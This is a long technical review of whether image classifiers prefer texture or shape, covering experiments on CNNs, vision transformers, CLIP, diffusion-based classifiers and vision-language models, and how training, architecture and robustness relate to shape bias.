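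### Outlines, glass figurines and scrambled parts

At about the same time, Baker and colleagues ran experiments that separated local shape from global shape. Their networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. VGG-19's top label matched neither the shape nor the texture for most of their 40 texture-filled silhouettes, so they also compared the probabilities that the network gave to the two categories. The texture category had the higher probability for 23 images and the shape category for 17.

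This near-even split combines very different results for manmade objects and animals. The shape category was more probable for 14 of the 20 manmade objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Its average probability was 17.9% for manmade objects and 1.75% for animals, while that of the texture category was between 3% and 4% for both. A network's texture bias may therefore depend a good deal on which objects the images contain. In the standard set of Geirhos and colleagues, five of the 16 categories are animals.

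Baker and colleagues suggested that a network may learn to give texture less weight for furniture than for animals, because a sofa can have almost any upholstery, whereas leopards all have much the same fur. They also suggested that shape is a less reliable cue for animals because their outline changes as they move. A third possibility was that the network may use only small pieces of contour, which distinguish tools and instruments better than they distinguish animals. The claw of a hammer is enough to tell it from other tools with a handle, but most four-legged animals have similar legs and backs, and differ more in their overall proportions.

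The next experiments reduced the influence of texture by using images without the object's usual surface. On 20 photographs of glass figurines, neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the right category first for any image. VGG-19 included it in its top five for two of them, a shark and a grand piano, but failed on five more glass pianos. Many of the wrong labels were kitchen objects made of glass or metal, such as "water jug". Outline drawings were no easier. VGG-19 included the right category in its top five for two of 40 drawings, and AlexNet did so for one.

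Black silhouettes gave a very different result. VGG-19 ranked the right category first for 12 of 40 and included it in its top five for 20, of which 13 were manmade objects and 7 were animals. It must have used some information about contours, since all the silhouettes had the same colour and no inner detail. But when Baker and colleagues changed the colours and kept the outlines the same, the right category made the top five for only 7 white figures on black and 9 red figures on white. Surface colour affected the labels even when it carried no useful information. Making the cannon red, for example, brought "fire engine" into the top five.

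Baker and colleagues then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and altered them in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other they gave the outline a sawtooth edge, which changed the local contours but kept the global shape. A separate group of ten students saw each version.

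| | VGG-19: right category in top five | People: correct after a one-second view |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged parts | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

VGG-19 missed only one rearranged object, a shirt, for which its top five labels included "sweatshirt". But most of the students could not identify the rearranged objects, and even with unlimited time they got only 37% right. For objects with the sawtooth edge, VGG-19's labels included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, probably because the jagged outline looked like curly fur.

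Six images are a small sample, and the sawtooth edge removed local contours but also added a pattern that resembled the coat of certain dogs. The failures therefore don't prove that the network was insensitive to global shape. The rearranged silhouettes are stronger evidence, because a network that needed the parts of a camel in their proper places should not have recognised the camel after they had moved. The rearrangement still had some effect, since the probability of the right category was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes.

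These results suggest another reading of the texture answers that Geirhos and colleagues reported. The textures in their images contain pieces of contour, so a network that labels a bear with clock texture as a clock might be responding to the rims and hands of the clock faces. Baker and colleagues' findings suggest that such fragments are enough for a CNN to recognize an object. People and networks may therefore differ partly because people rely on global shape and networks on local shape.

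Baker and colleagues went further, concluding that CNNs trained to recognise objects do not appear to represent global shape at all. But they measured only output labels and probabilities, so their experiments cannot rule out what they call the latency problem, the possibility that a network represents global shape internally but does not use it to classify images.

### Monkeys on the same images

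If people favoured shape simply because they have a biological visual system, other primates should favour it too. Zaidi and Kar (2024) tested this with two macaques in *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*. They trained the monkeys to choose between pairs of object categories, drawn from ten in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then showed the monkeys the conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues, along with images in which shape and texture agreed.

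When the two cues agreed, the monkeys' accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the shape. When the cues conflicted, accuracy varied widely with the pairing of shape and texture. For elephant shapes with chair texture, accuracy in identifying the shape dropped to 0.14. Chance was 0.5 because there were two options, so the monkeys were regularly choosing the other option rather than guessing. Zaidi and Kar concluded that macaques' use of shape depends on context and is less robust than people's.

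The evidence comes from a conference abstract on two monkeys, and the elephant with chair texture is a single, striking pairing. The training may also matter, because the monkeys, like the networks, learned the task from photographs in which shape and texture go together, and the training did not require the monkeys to prefer either cue.

In *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*, researchers recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques as they viewed a different set of images, in which shape, texture and pose varied independently. The neurons responded reliably to both shape and texture, but the researchers could decode texture more accurately. Matching images by their neural responses also favored shared texture over shared shape. A preference for texture therefore does not by itself show that a visual system works differently from a primate's, or that it fails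 to encode shape.

### A choice between conflicting cues

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures rather than global object shapes". However, the conflict experiment measures which cue a network prefers, not whether it depends on that cue, and it counts only answers that matched one of the two cues. ResNet-50 chose texture in 77.9% of those answers, yet it named 54% of the objects from black silhouettes, which have no texture.

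The scores also describe particular trained networks rather than CNNs in general. The same ResNet-50 architecture had a shape bias of 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer predicts the category.

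## Does the preference for texture come from the training or from the architecture?

ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, with no change to its architecture. A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what operation each layer performs, and which units feed into which others. Training sets the weights. Training on new images reversed the preference for texture, so the architecture alone does not determine it. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the preference is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

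A 2026 position paper argues instead that the preference comes from the architecture. The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. One is whether a CNN can learn to prefer shape, and the other is which cue it learns when either would be enough to predict the right label.

### Training on images whose texture is useless

Stylized-ImageNet is a harder task than ImageNet, because a network that follows the painted textures gets the labels wrong. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on stylised images reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy, against 92.9% for one trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet. The ImageNet network scored 16.4% on stylised images, whereas the stylised network scored 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape features carry over well to new kinds of image. However, they started the stylised training from a network already trained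 on ImageNet, because this gave better results, so some of the 82.6% may come from that earlier training. This doesn't weaken the finding about shape bias, because the network began with a preference for texture and lost it during the stylised training.

### How far small patches go

To check that classifying stylised images requires more than local detail, Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge designed to ignore how the parts of an image are arranged. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which most of the 3-by-3 filters are replaced by 1-by-1 filters. Its last convolutional layer therefore has a receptive field only 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, in an image 224 pixels wide. The network scores each patch for each category and averages the scores over all patches, so an image of five separate wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

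The table shows top-5 accuracy when Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested each network on the same kind of image. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Network | Largest patch it can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

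Using the whole image instead of 33-pixel patches raises accuracy by 6.5 points on photographs and by 30 points on stylised images. So a network trained on ImageNet gains little from learning how the parts of an object fit together, while one trained on Stylized-ImageNet gains a lot.

BagNets use local features, but these aren't always textures. Brendel and Bethge identified the image patches that contributed most to each category. BagNets recognised flamingos mainly by the beak. For the tench, a large fish, the most important patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to pose with their catch. A beak is a piece of contour, and stylisation partly preserves such pieces, which may be why BagNet-33 still classifies almost half of the stylised images correctly.

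Ordinary CNNs can combine distant parts of an image, but after ImageNet training they don't always do so. Brendel and Bethge masked several separate patches of a photograph, individually and then together. In a BagNet, if the patches are far enough apart, the effects of masking each one add up exactly to the effect of masking them all. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper networks the parts interacted more, so architecture has some influence on how much of the image a network uses jointly.

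### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for less extreme influences than training on paintings, and first checked whether CNNs find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using the shape as the correct label in one run and the texture in another. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of little Es, so shape and texture are both letters at different scales. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and in less time. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches was worse at the large letters, as expected if recognizing them requires seeing the whole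 figure.

So the architecture doesn't prevent a CNN from learning shape. Hermann and colleagues next examined how training photographs are prepared. The standard recipe cuts a random rectangle from each picture, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A crop of a cat may contain only a flank, which shows plenty of fur but little outline. When they cropped from the centre instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50, from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet and from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG-16. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

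They also altered the photographs at random by distorting the colours, blurring or adding noise. These changes leave outlines mostly intact but make fine surface detail less reliable. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it, and every row uses a ResNet-50.

| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
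| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The network ended up preferring shape even though it was trained without any paintings. The share of its answers that matched either cue barely changed, from about 60% at the start to about 62% at the end, so its shape preference rose because answers shifted from texture to shape.

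A network's shape bias can rise even when it chooses the shape hardly more often. Hermann and colleagues also varied the training objective, the task a network is trained to do. They trained one network to identify how many quarter turns a photograph had been rotated. They then froze its convolutional layers, trained new final layers to name ImageNet categories, and measured a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for ordinary training. Its answers matched the shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%), but texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, mostly replaced by answers that matched neither cue. SimCLR, a method that trains a network to recognise two altered versions of one photograph as the same, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But ordinary training with SimCLR's alterations gave 40.4%, so the alterations seem to matter more than the objective.

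Other work with a fixed architecture also suggests that the preference depends on training. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training and found shape biases as far apart as 13% and 81%. The number of training images did not explain the differences. A ResNet-50 whose training drew on 100 million additional photographs had a shape bias of 21%, the same as the standard network.

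A small change inside the network can also shift its preference towards shape. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) took a ResNet-18 trained on photographs from 20 ImageNet categories and froze all its filters. They then trained only its normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift each channel, on stylised images. Afterwards, the network labelled 130 of 400 conflict images by shape, up from 63. They concluded that a normally trained CNN already has shape-based features but gives them little weight. Their experiment supports this claim about encoding only indirectly.

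### How much the architecture matters

Architectures still differ in shape bias when training is held roughly constant. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and VGG-16 with the same recipe and measured shape biases of 28.2% and 11.2%. This 17-point gap is larger than the effect of centre cropping on any single network, but much smaller than the 43 points that ResNet-50 gained from all the changes in the table.

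Designing networks to mirror the visual pathway of primates did not help much. Hermann and colleagues tested three such networks, called CORnets, which scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. The highest-scoring version had recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into it.

They also replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation used in transformers. Shape bias was 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of the convolutional version. This suggests that convolution itself does not cause the preference for texture. However, each position in the attention network could still draw only on a 7-by-7 neighbourhood in the layer below, and these local connections could equally be the cause.

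One finding fits badly with the idea that training on photographs creates the preference for texture. Tartaglini and colleagues tested networks on invented shapes with invented textures, on white backgrounds, and found markedly more shape bias in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 than in the same network with random weights. Their measure compares activations rather than labels, which a network with random weights cannot meaningfully assign, so the result is better evidence about the untrained architecture than about how a trained network classifies.

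### Squares with gratings, circles with dots

Ali Kayyam of the company BrainChip makes the fullest case for the architecture in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a position paper for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Kayyam (2026) argues that convolution favours texture because each filter covers a small neighbourhood, and pooling discards the exact spatial relations that make up a global shape. On this view, more varied training images would change the network's behaviour but not this mechanism, so the preference for texture should return when the images change again. The published abstract, titled *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the bias "fundamentally rooted in architectural inductive biases". An inductive bias is a tendency to settle on one solution when several fit the training data equally well.

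Kayyam's experiment isolates this tendency. The training set contains 5,000 tiny images, 28 by 28 pixels, of two kinds. Squares always have a grating of parallel lines on them, and circles always have dots. Size and position vary at random. A network can get every label right from the outline alone or from the pattern alone, and nothing in the labels favours either. The pattern stays within the object, which avoids the textured backgrounds of the standard conflict images. Kayyam trained each network from scratch ten times, without altering the images, and tested it under four conditions:

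- the original pairing of shape and texture
- the pairing reversed, with dotted squares and striped circles
- texture alone, filling the whole image
- shape alone, with the texture neutralised

All the networks were almost perfect on the original pairing of shape and texture. When Kayyam reversed the pairing, accuracy collapsed because the networks' answers followed the texture. Accuracy was also consistently higher for texture alone than for shape alone. Kayyam presents these results as a reply to studies that weaken one cue at a time, such as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, and attributes their different results to traces of the weakened cue.

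The choice of networks is a problem for the argument. Besides a CNN, Kayyam tested a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no small filters or pooling, and in which every first-layer unit receives input from every pixel. Kayyam reports the preference for texture without exempting either network, and notes that in an MLP any reliance on texture "must emerge from data alone". If the MLP did prefer texture, convolution cannot be necessary for the preference, and something all the networks shared, such as the images or the training procedure, is a more likely cause. Convolution might still strengthen the preference, but testing this would require comparing how strongly the CNN and the MLP prefer texture when both are equally able to learn each cue.

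The images also make texture easier to learn than shape. Lines and dots cover the whole object, so almost any part of it shows which texture it has. A square and a circle differ only along the boundary, and at this resolution small ones differ by only a few pixels. A learner with no built-in preference for texture might still learn it first. Kayyam accepts that networks prefer features that are easy to extract, and replies that they behave "exactly as architecture, objective, and optimization dictate". But this attributes the behaviour partly to the objective and the optimisation, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

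Hermann and colleagues' results are compatible with Kayyam's. Hermann and colleagues found that CNNs learned the large letters of Navon figures when only the large letter predicted the label, whereas Kayyam's networks had two perfect cues and relied on one. A more informative experiment would train networks on Navon figures in which both letters predict the label, then test them on figures in which the letters disagree. Neither letter would be a simpler pattern than the other, so if CNNs consistently relied on the small letters and MLPs did not, that would be good evidence for an architectural cause.

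Another of Kayyam's objections to the case for training is that a high shape bias may come from fragments of contour rather than an object's overall form. The BagNet results partly address this. On stylised images, a full ResNet-50 beat a network limited to 33-pixel patches by 30 points, so it must have used larger structures or relations between distant parts. These results don't show that it represents a whole object as people do.

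### Keeping only the strongest activations

Changing the architecture can sometimes shift the preference. Kayyam's fourth network was a sparse CNN, in which only some units are active for each image. Trained on the same images with the same objective, it was substantially more accurate than the ordinary CNN on reversed pairings and on shape alone. But it brought no improvement on textured versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, standard sets of handwritten digit and clothing images. Kayyam therefore calls it a proof of principle and recommends other designs, including networks with feedback connections and networks that explicitly represent how parts relate to a whole.

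*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports a related effect in larger networks. It uses a Top-K operation, which keeps the K largest activations in a group and sets the others to zero. With K = 2, for example, activations of (5, 1, 0, 4) become (5, 0, 0, 4). Adding this operation to already trained CNNs raised their shape bias, and training them with it raised the bias further. Texture synthesis showed that the strongest activations carried more of the image's structure and the weaker ones more of its texture.

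This is evidence that architecture matters, since the first result required no new training. It also means that ordinary training had already produced activations that a simple filter could use to favour shape. The effect therefore depends on both the weights learned from photographs and the filter built into the design.

### Does a preference for shape bring robustness?

Much of the interest in changing the preference came from Geirhos and colleagues' argument that a network that relies on shape should cope better with degraded images, because noise, rain and snow easily spoil local texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable. They tested this on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression. Its summary score, the mean corruption error, compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, and lower is better. A standard ResNet-50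 scored 76.7, while one trained jointly on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet scored 69.3 and improved on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which it had seen in training.

Joint training had other benefits. After further training on ordinary ImageNet, the network reached a top-1 accuracy of 76.7% on that dataset, slightly above the standard network's 76.1%. A system for locating objects in photographs also had a higher detection score when built on this network, 75.1 instead of 70.7.

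The network with a shape bias of 81%, trained only on stylised images, had a mean corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network. It handled noise better, but zoom blur and changes of brightness much worse. Its error was higher partly because it was less accurate to begin with, at 60.2% top-1 accuracy on clean photographs. The corruptions reduced its accuracy less than the standard network's, but a strong preference for shape was not enough to make it more accurate on damaged images.

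Stylised training makes texture useless and also shows the network a far greater variety of images. Mummadi and colleagues separated these two effects with edge maps (edge drawings of the training photographs), which remove texture without adding variety of style. They trained ResNet-18s on different combinations of images, mixing in ordinary photographs in the final stage so that all the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table gives the networks' answers to 100 conflict images, the shape bias calculated from the numbers of shape and texture answers, and the networks' average accuracy on corrupted images.

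| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

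Training on edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but made it slightly less robust. Every network that saw stylised images was more robust than the two that did not, and the most robust of them had a lower shape bias than the edge-map network. Mummadi and colleagues rank the networks by the number of shape answers, which puts edge maps ahead of stylised photographs. The usual formula reverses that order, because the network trained on stylised photographs gave almost no texture answers. Under either measure, their conclusion holds that accuracy on corrupted images does not rise steadily with shape bias.

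A hundred images is a small sample, but the pattern recurred with 200 categories and in three other architectures. In one of these, DenseNet-121, blending photographs with plain edge maps gave 65.0% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 79.0% for stylised edge maps. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues therefore attribute the robustness to varied appearances in training, as long as the images stay fairly close to natural ones, and treat the higher shape bias as a by-product.

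Gavrikov and Keuper likewise found no general link between shape bias and robustness across their 48 ResNet-50s. The one regular pattern was that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell as shape bias rose. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Among these, networks with a shape bias of about 50% were the most resistant to such changes. These results are correlations, and the adversarially trained networks were all very similar. The results also depend on the standard conflict images. Kim and colleagues found that scores on those images only partially reflect shape-focused training, so a better measure of shape use might reveal a link.

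Accuracy fell when Gavrikov and Keuper varied the training and kept the architecture. Hermann and colleagues found an apparently opposite result, that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy, across 16 high-performing networks that differed in architecture but shared their training settings. Better architectures seem to extract more shape from the same photographs, whereas training a given architecture to rely more on shape makes it lose some local detail that is useful on ImageNet.

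The benefit is clearer on images that lack an object's usual texture. Gavrikov and Keuper found that, among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylised pictures. Hermann and colleagues found that ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.9% as its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 48.7%. Accuracy then stayed at about 30.5% as shape bias increased to 62.2%.

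## Do vision transformers and large-scale models prefer shape?

Some large models prefer shape. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters (trainable weights) reached a shape bias of 87%, and image generators converted into classifiers reached 92% to 99%, the same range as individual people. Smaller transformers trained on ImageNet photographs tend to choose texture slightly more often than shape, and models that answer questions about images mostly have a shape bias of around 60%.

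These models differ from ResNet-50 in more than architecture. They were trained on more or different images, some take inputs of a different size, and many choose directly among the 16 category names instead of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Any of these can change the score.

### Attention compared with convolution

The first comparisons appeared in 2021, and each tried to hold something constant. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) compared four vision transformers with a ResNet-50 trained on the same data. All five networks learned first from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million images, and then from standard ImageNet. For each conflict image, the researchers added up the probabilities of the ImageNet labels in each of the 16 categories. The transformers had a higher shape bias than the ResNet.

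The transformers matched people more closely than the ResNet did in which images were hard. But the ResNet was closer to people when Tuli and colleagues compared which wrong category each network chose, across all 240 possible confusions. Shape bias does not capture this difference because it leaves out every wrong answer except the texture category.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared networks of similar size. DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, which has 23 million, when both were trained on ordinary ImageNet. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, DeiT-S reached a shape bias of 93%, close to the human average of 96%, but it labelled only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. ResNet-50 had reached 81% when it was originally trained on Stylized-ImageNet. The two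 training recipes differed, so the 12-point gap is not purely an effect of attention.

The same paper shows that one network can have two shape biases. A transformer of this kind processes an extra list of numbers, the class token, alongside the image patches, and uses that token to predict the label. Naseer and colleagues added a second token, the shape token, and trained it to imitate a CNN trained on Stylized-ImageNet. In DeiT-S, the shape bias was 39% for labels from the class token and 47% for labels from the shape token. They present this as a network with both a high shape bias and a high texture bias, though the shape token's labels still matched texture slightly more often than shape.

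The transformers' advantage seems to come from how much of the image each layer can combine, and may not depend on attention itself. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) describes RepLKNet, a CNN with filters as large as 31 by 31 instead of the usual 3 by 3. RepLKNet had a higher shape bias than Swin, a transformer of similar overall design that restricts attention to local windows. A version with 3-by-3 filters scored about the same as ResNet-152. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that local attention gave about the same shape bias as convolution.

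CNNs also vary considerably. In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) measured a shape bias of 18% for a ResNet-101, 35% for ConvNeXt-L (a newer CNN) and 46% for RegNetY. RegNetY's figure is close to the 45% that other researchers obtained for ViT-B/16, a standard transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

In a name such as ViT-B/16, the letter gives the size of the transformer and the number gives the width of its patches in pixels. Larger patches also raise the shape-bias score, but studies disagree about how. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) and *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (2021) both report that transformers with 32-pixel patches name the shape more often than those with 16-pixel patches. *FlexiViT* (2022) studies a transformer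 that can work with many patch sizes. It finds that shape bias rises with patch size mainly because the network names the texture less often, so the higher score does not mean that the network recognises more shapes.

An advantage on conflict images may not carry over to other tests of shape. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tests whether networks can name objects from fragments of their contours, shown as dots or short line segments. Among networks trained only on standard ImageNet, CNNs were right 32.5% of the time and transformers 31.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

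### More images and more parameters

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 networks on the conflict images and 16 other sets of altered images. Every network received images 224 pixels wide, and the usual mapping converted the ImageNet-trained networks' outputs into 16 categories. The training sets ranged from about one million images to almost a billion.

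The transformers had a higher shape bias than most standard CNNs. CNNs with adversarial training had a higher shape bias than nearly all the other networks, and it rose steadily with the strength of that training. So changing how a CNN was trained could raise shape bias more than switching to a transformer did.

In the 2021 comparison, architecture and data also seemed to have an additive effect. Transformers trained on one million images beat standard CNNs, and training on 14 million brought a further gain. These gains were in average accuracy across all 17 image sets, most of which test noise, blur and similar distortions, so they aren't evidence that more data raises the shape bias. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, training on 100 million additional photographs did not change ResNet-50's shape-bias score.

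The best-known case for scale is ViT-22B, which Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) describe in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. They trained it on about four billion images, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet in three versions, with inputs 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The 384-pixel version had the 87% shape bias, the 224-pixel version was the most accurate on altered images, and the 560-pixel version made the most human-like errors.

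A larger input adds no detail, because the conflict images are only 224 pixels wide and have to be enlarged. Enlarging them makes each patch cover a smaller piece of the object, but this has little effect in at least one other model, the version of CLIP discussed below, which scored 60.2% at 224 pixels and 59.8% at 336.

ViT-22B shows that a very large transformer can prefer shape, but it is unclear whether its parameter count or its training images were responsible. ViT-L, a transformer trained on 14 million images, had a shape bias of 42%. ViT-22B had about 70 times as many parameters and was trained on nearly 300 times as many images. Separating the two effects would require training a smaller transformer on ViT-22B's four billion images, or ViT-22B on 14 million, and comparing the models on the same conflict images.

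### CLIP: captions instead of labels

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar if the text belongs to the image and dissimilar if it does not. To classify an image, a researcher encodes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the category whose list is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories.

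In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) measured a shape bias of about 60% for CLIP with a ViT-L/14 image encoder. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 21%, slightly below the 22% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Training on captions therefore does not produce a preference for shape in every architecture.

The gain in shape bias from CLIP training does not seem to require a transformer. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared a vision transformer with ConvNeXt, using supervised and CLIP-trained versions of each. The CLIP-trained version had a higher shape bias in both architectures. The transformer scored higher than ConvNeXt under both kinds of training, but only marginally with CLIP. ResNet-50 may have gained nothing from captions because it is smaller or has an older design.

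Better labels are another possible explanation for CLIP's results, since some of ImageNet's labels are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2021 by using CLIP to relabel all the ImageNet training images and training a ResNet-50 on the new labels. The retrained network was no more robust to altered images than an ordinary ResNet-50.

CLIP's preference for shape can weaken with further training. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the shape bias of the 336-pixel version fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. About 83% of its answers matched one of the two cues both before and after, so the network had not simply become worse at the task. These figures imply that shape answers fell from 50% to 27% of the images and texture answers rose from 34% to 56%. The answer format also changed from 16 names to 1,000 labels, which may explain part of the drop. ViT-22B, however, kept a high shape bias after its own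 fine-tuning on ImageNet.

The text that accompanies each category name may also affect shape bias. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) report a shape bias of 80% for CLIP with one prompt per category, but 57% when they combined 80 differently worded prompts. Gavrikov and colleagues found no such effect, as the same CLIP model scored 60% or 61% with 80 prompts, with "a photo of a" before the category name, and with the name alone. Jaini and colleagues used "A bad photo of a" as their standard prompt, and the word "bad" might explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

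### How an image generator classifies

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a description. To use one as a classifier, Jaini and colleagues estimated how probable a given picture would be under each of 16 descriptions, such as "A bad photo of a dog". If all categories are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that the most likely category is the one whose description makes the picture most probable.

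Two of their three generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, so the method relies on their ability to remove noise. Take a conflict image of a dog with clock texture. The procedure adds random noise to it, and the generator then reconstructs the picture once for each of the 16 descriptions. If the reconstruction for "dog" is closer to the original than the one for "clock" or any other category, the answer is "dog". In symbols, the chosen category is

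$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x_t$ is the image after adding noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction for category $y$. The weight $w_t$ sets how much each noise level counts, and the error is averaged over many noise samples. Suppose the average error is 0.30 for "dog", 0.34 for "clock" and higher for everything else. The answer is then "dog", which counts as a shape answer even though the generator also reconstructed the image fairly well as a clock.

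The third generator, Parti, converts a picture into a sequence of tokens and predicts the probability of each token from the description and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole picture, so Parti needs only one pass per category and no added noise.

The table sets the generators beside other models that Jaini and colleagues list.

| Model | Training images | Input width (pixels) | How it answers | Shape bias |
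|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 224 | 1,000 labels mapped to 16 | 21% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 224 | 1,000 labels mapped to 16 | 42% |
| ViT-22B | 4 billion | 384 | 1,000 labels mapped to 16 | 87% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 400 million, with text | 224 | closest category text | 57% or 80% |
| Parti | fewer than ViT-22B | 256 | most probable description | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | fewer than ViT-22B | 512 | best reconstruction | 93% |
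| Imagen | fewer than ViT-22B | 64 | best reconstruction | 99% |

The generators are smaller than ViT-22B, so scale alone does not explain their scores. Jaini and colleagues found that the diffusion models' reconstructions had usually lost the misleading texture, and suggested that removing noise favours an image's coarse structure. Imagen's other results fit this idea, since it was as accurate as people on blurred images but much worse on images that keep only fine detail.

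Noise has a similar effect on an ordinary classifier. A ResNet-50 scored 57% after training on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models use, and 78% when the test images also contained the noise. Much of the generators' preference for shape could therefore come from the noise rather than from their ability to generate images, but noise can't explain Parti's 92%. Shrinking the conflict images from 224 to 64 pixels for Imagen removes fine texture before classification. This may have raised Imagen's score, although Stable Diffusion reached 93% with much larger inputs.

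### Vision-language models on two tasks

A vision-language model, such as GPT-4V or Gemini, connects an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a large language model. The encoder converts the image into a sequence of vectors, called vision tokens, which the language model processes together with the user's text.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested such models on the 1,200 conflict images with two tasks. In the question task, they asked "Which option best describes the image?", listed the 16 category names with letters, and required a one-letter reply. In the captioning task, the prompt was "Describe the image. Keep your response short." A separate text-comparison model then assigned each caption to the closest category name. The table shows some of the results. "Matched" is the share of all answers that matched either cue, which they call accuracy.

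| Model | Question: shape bias | Question: matched | Caption: shape bias | Caption: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72.3% | 67.7% | 80.7% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82.3% | 63.2% | 68.0% |
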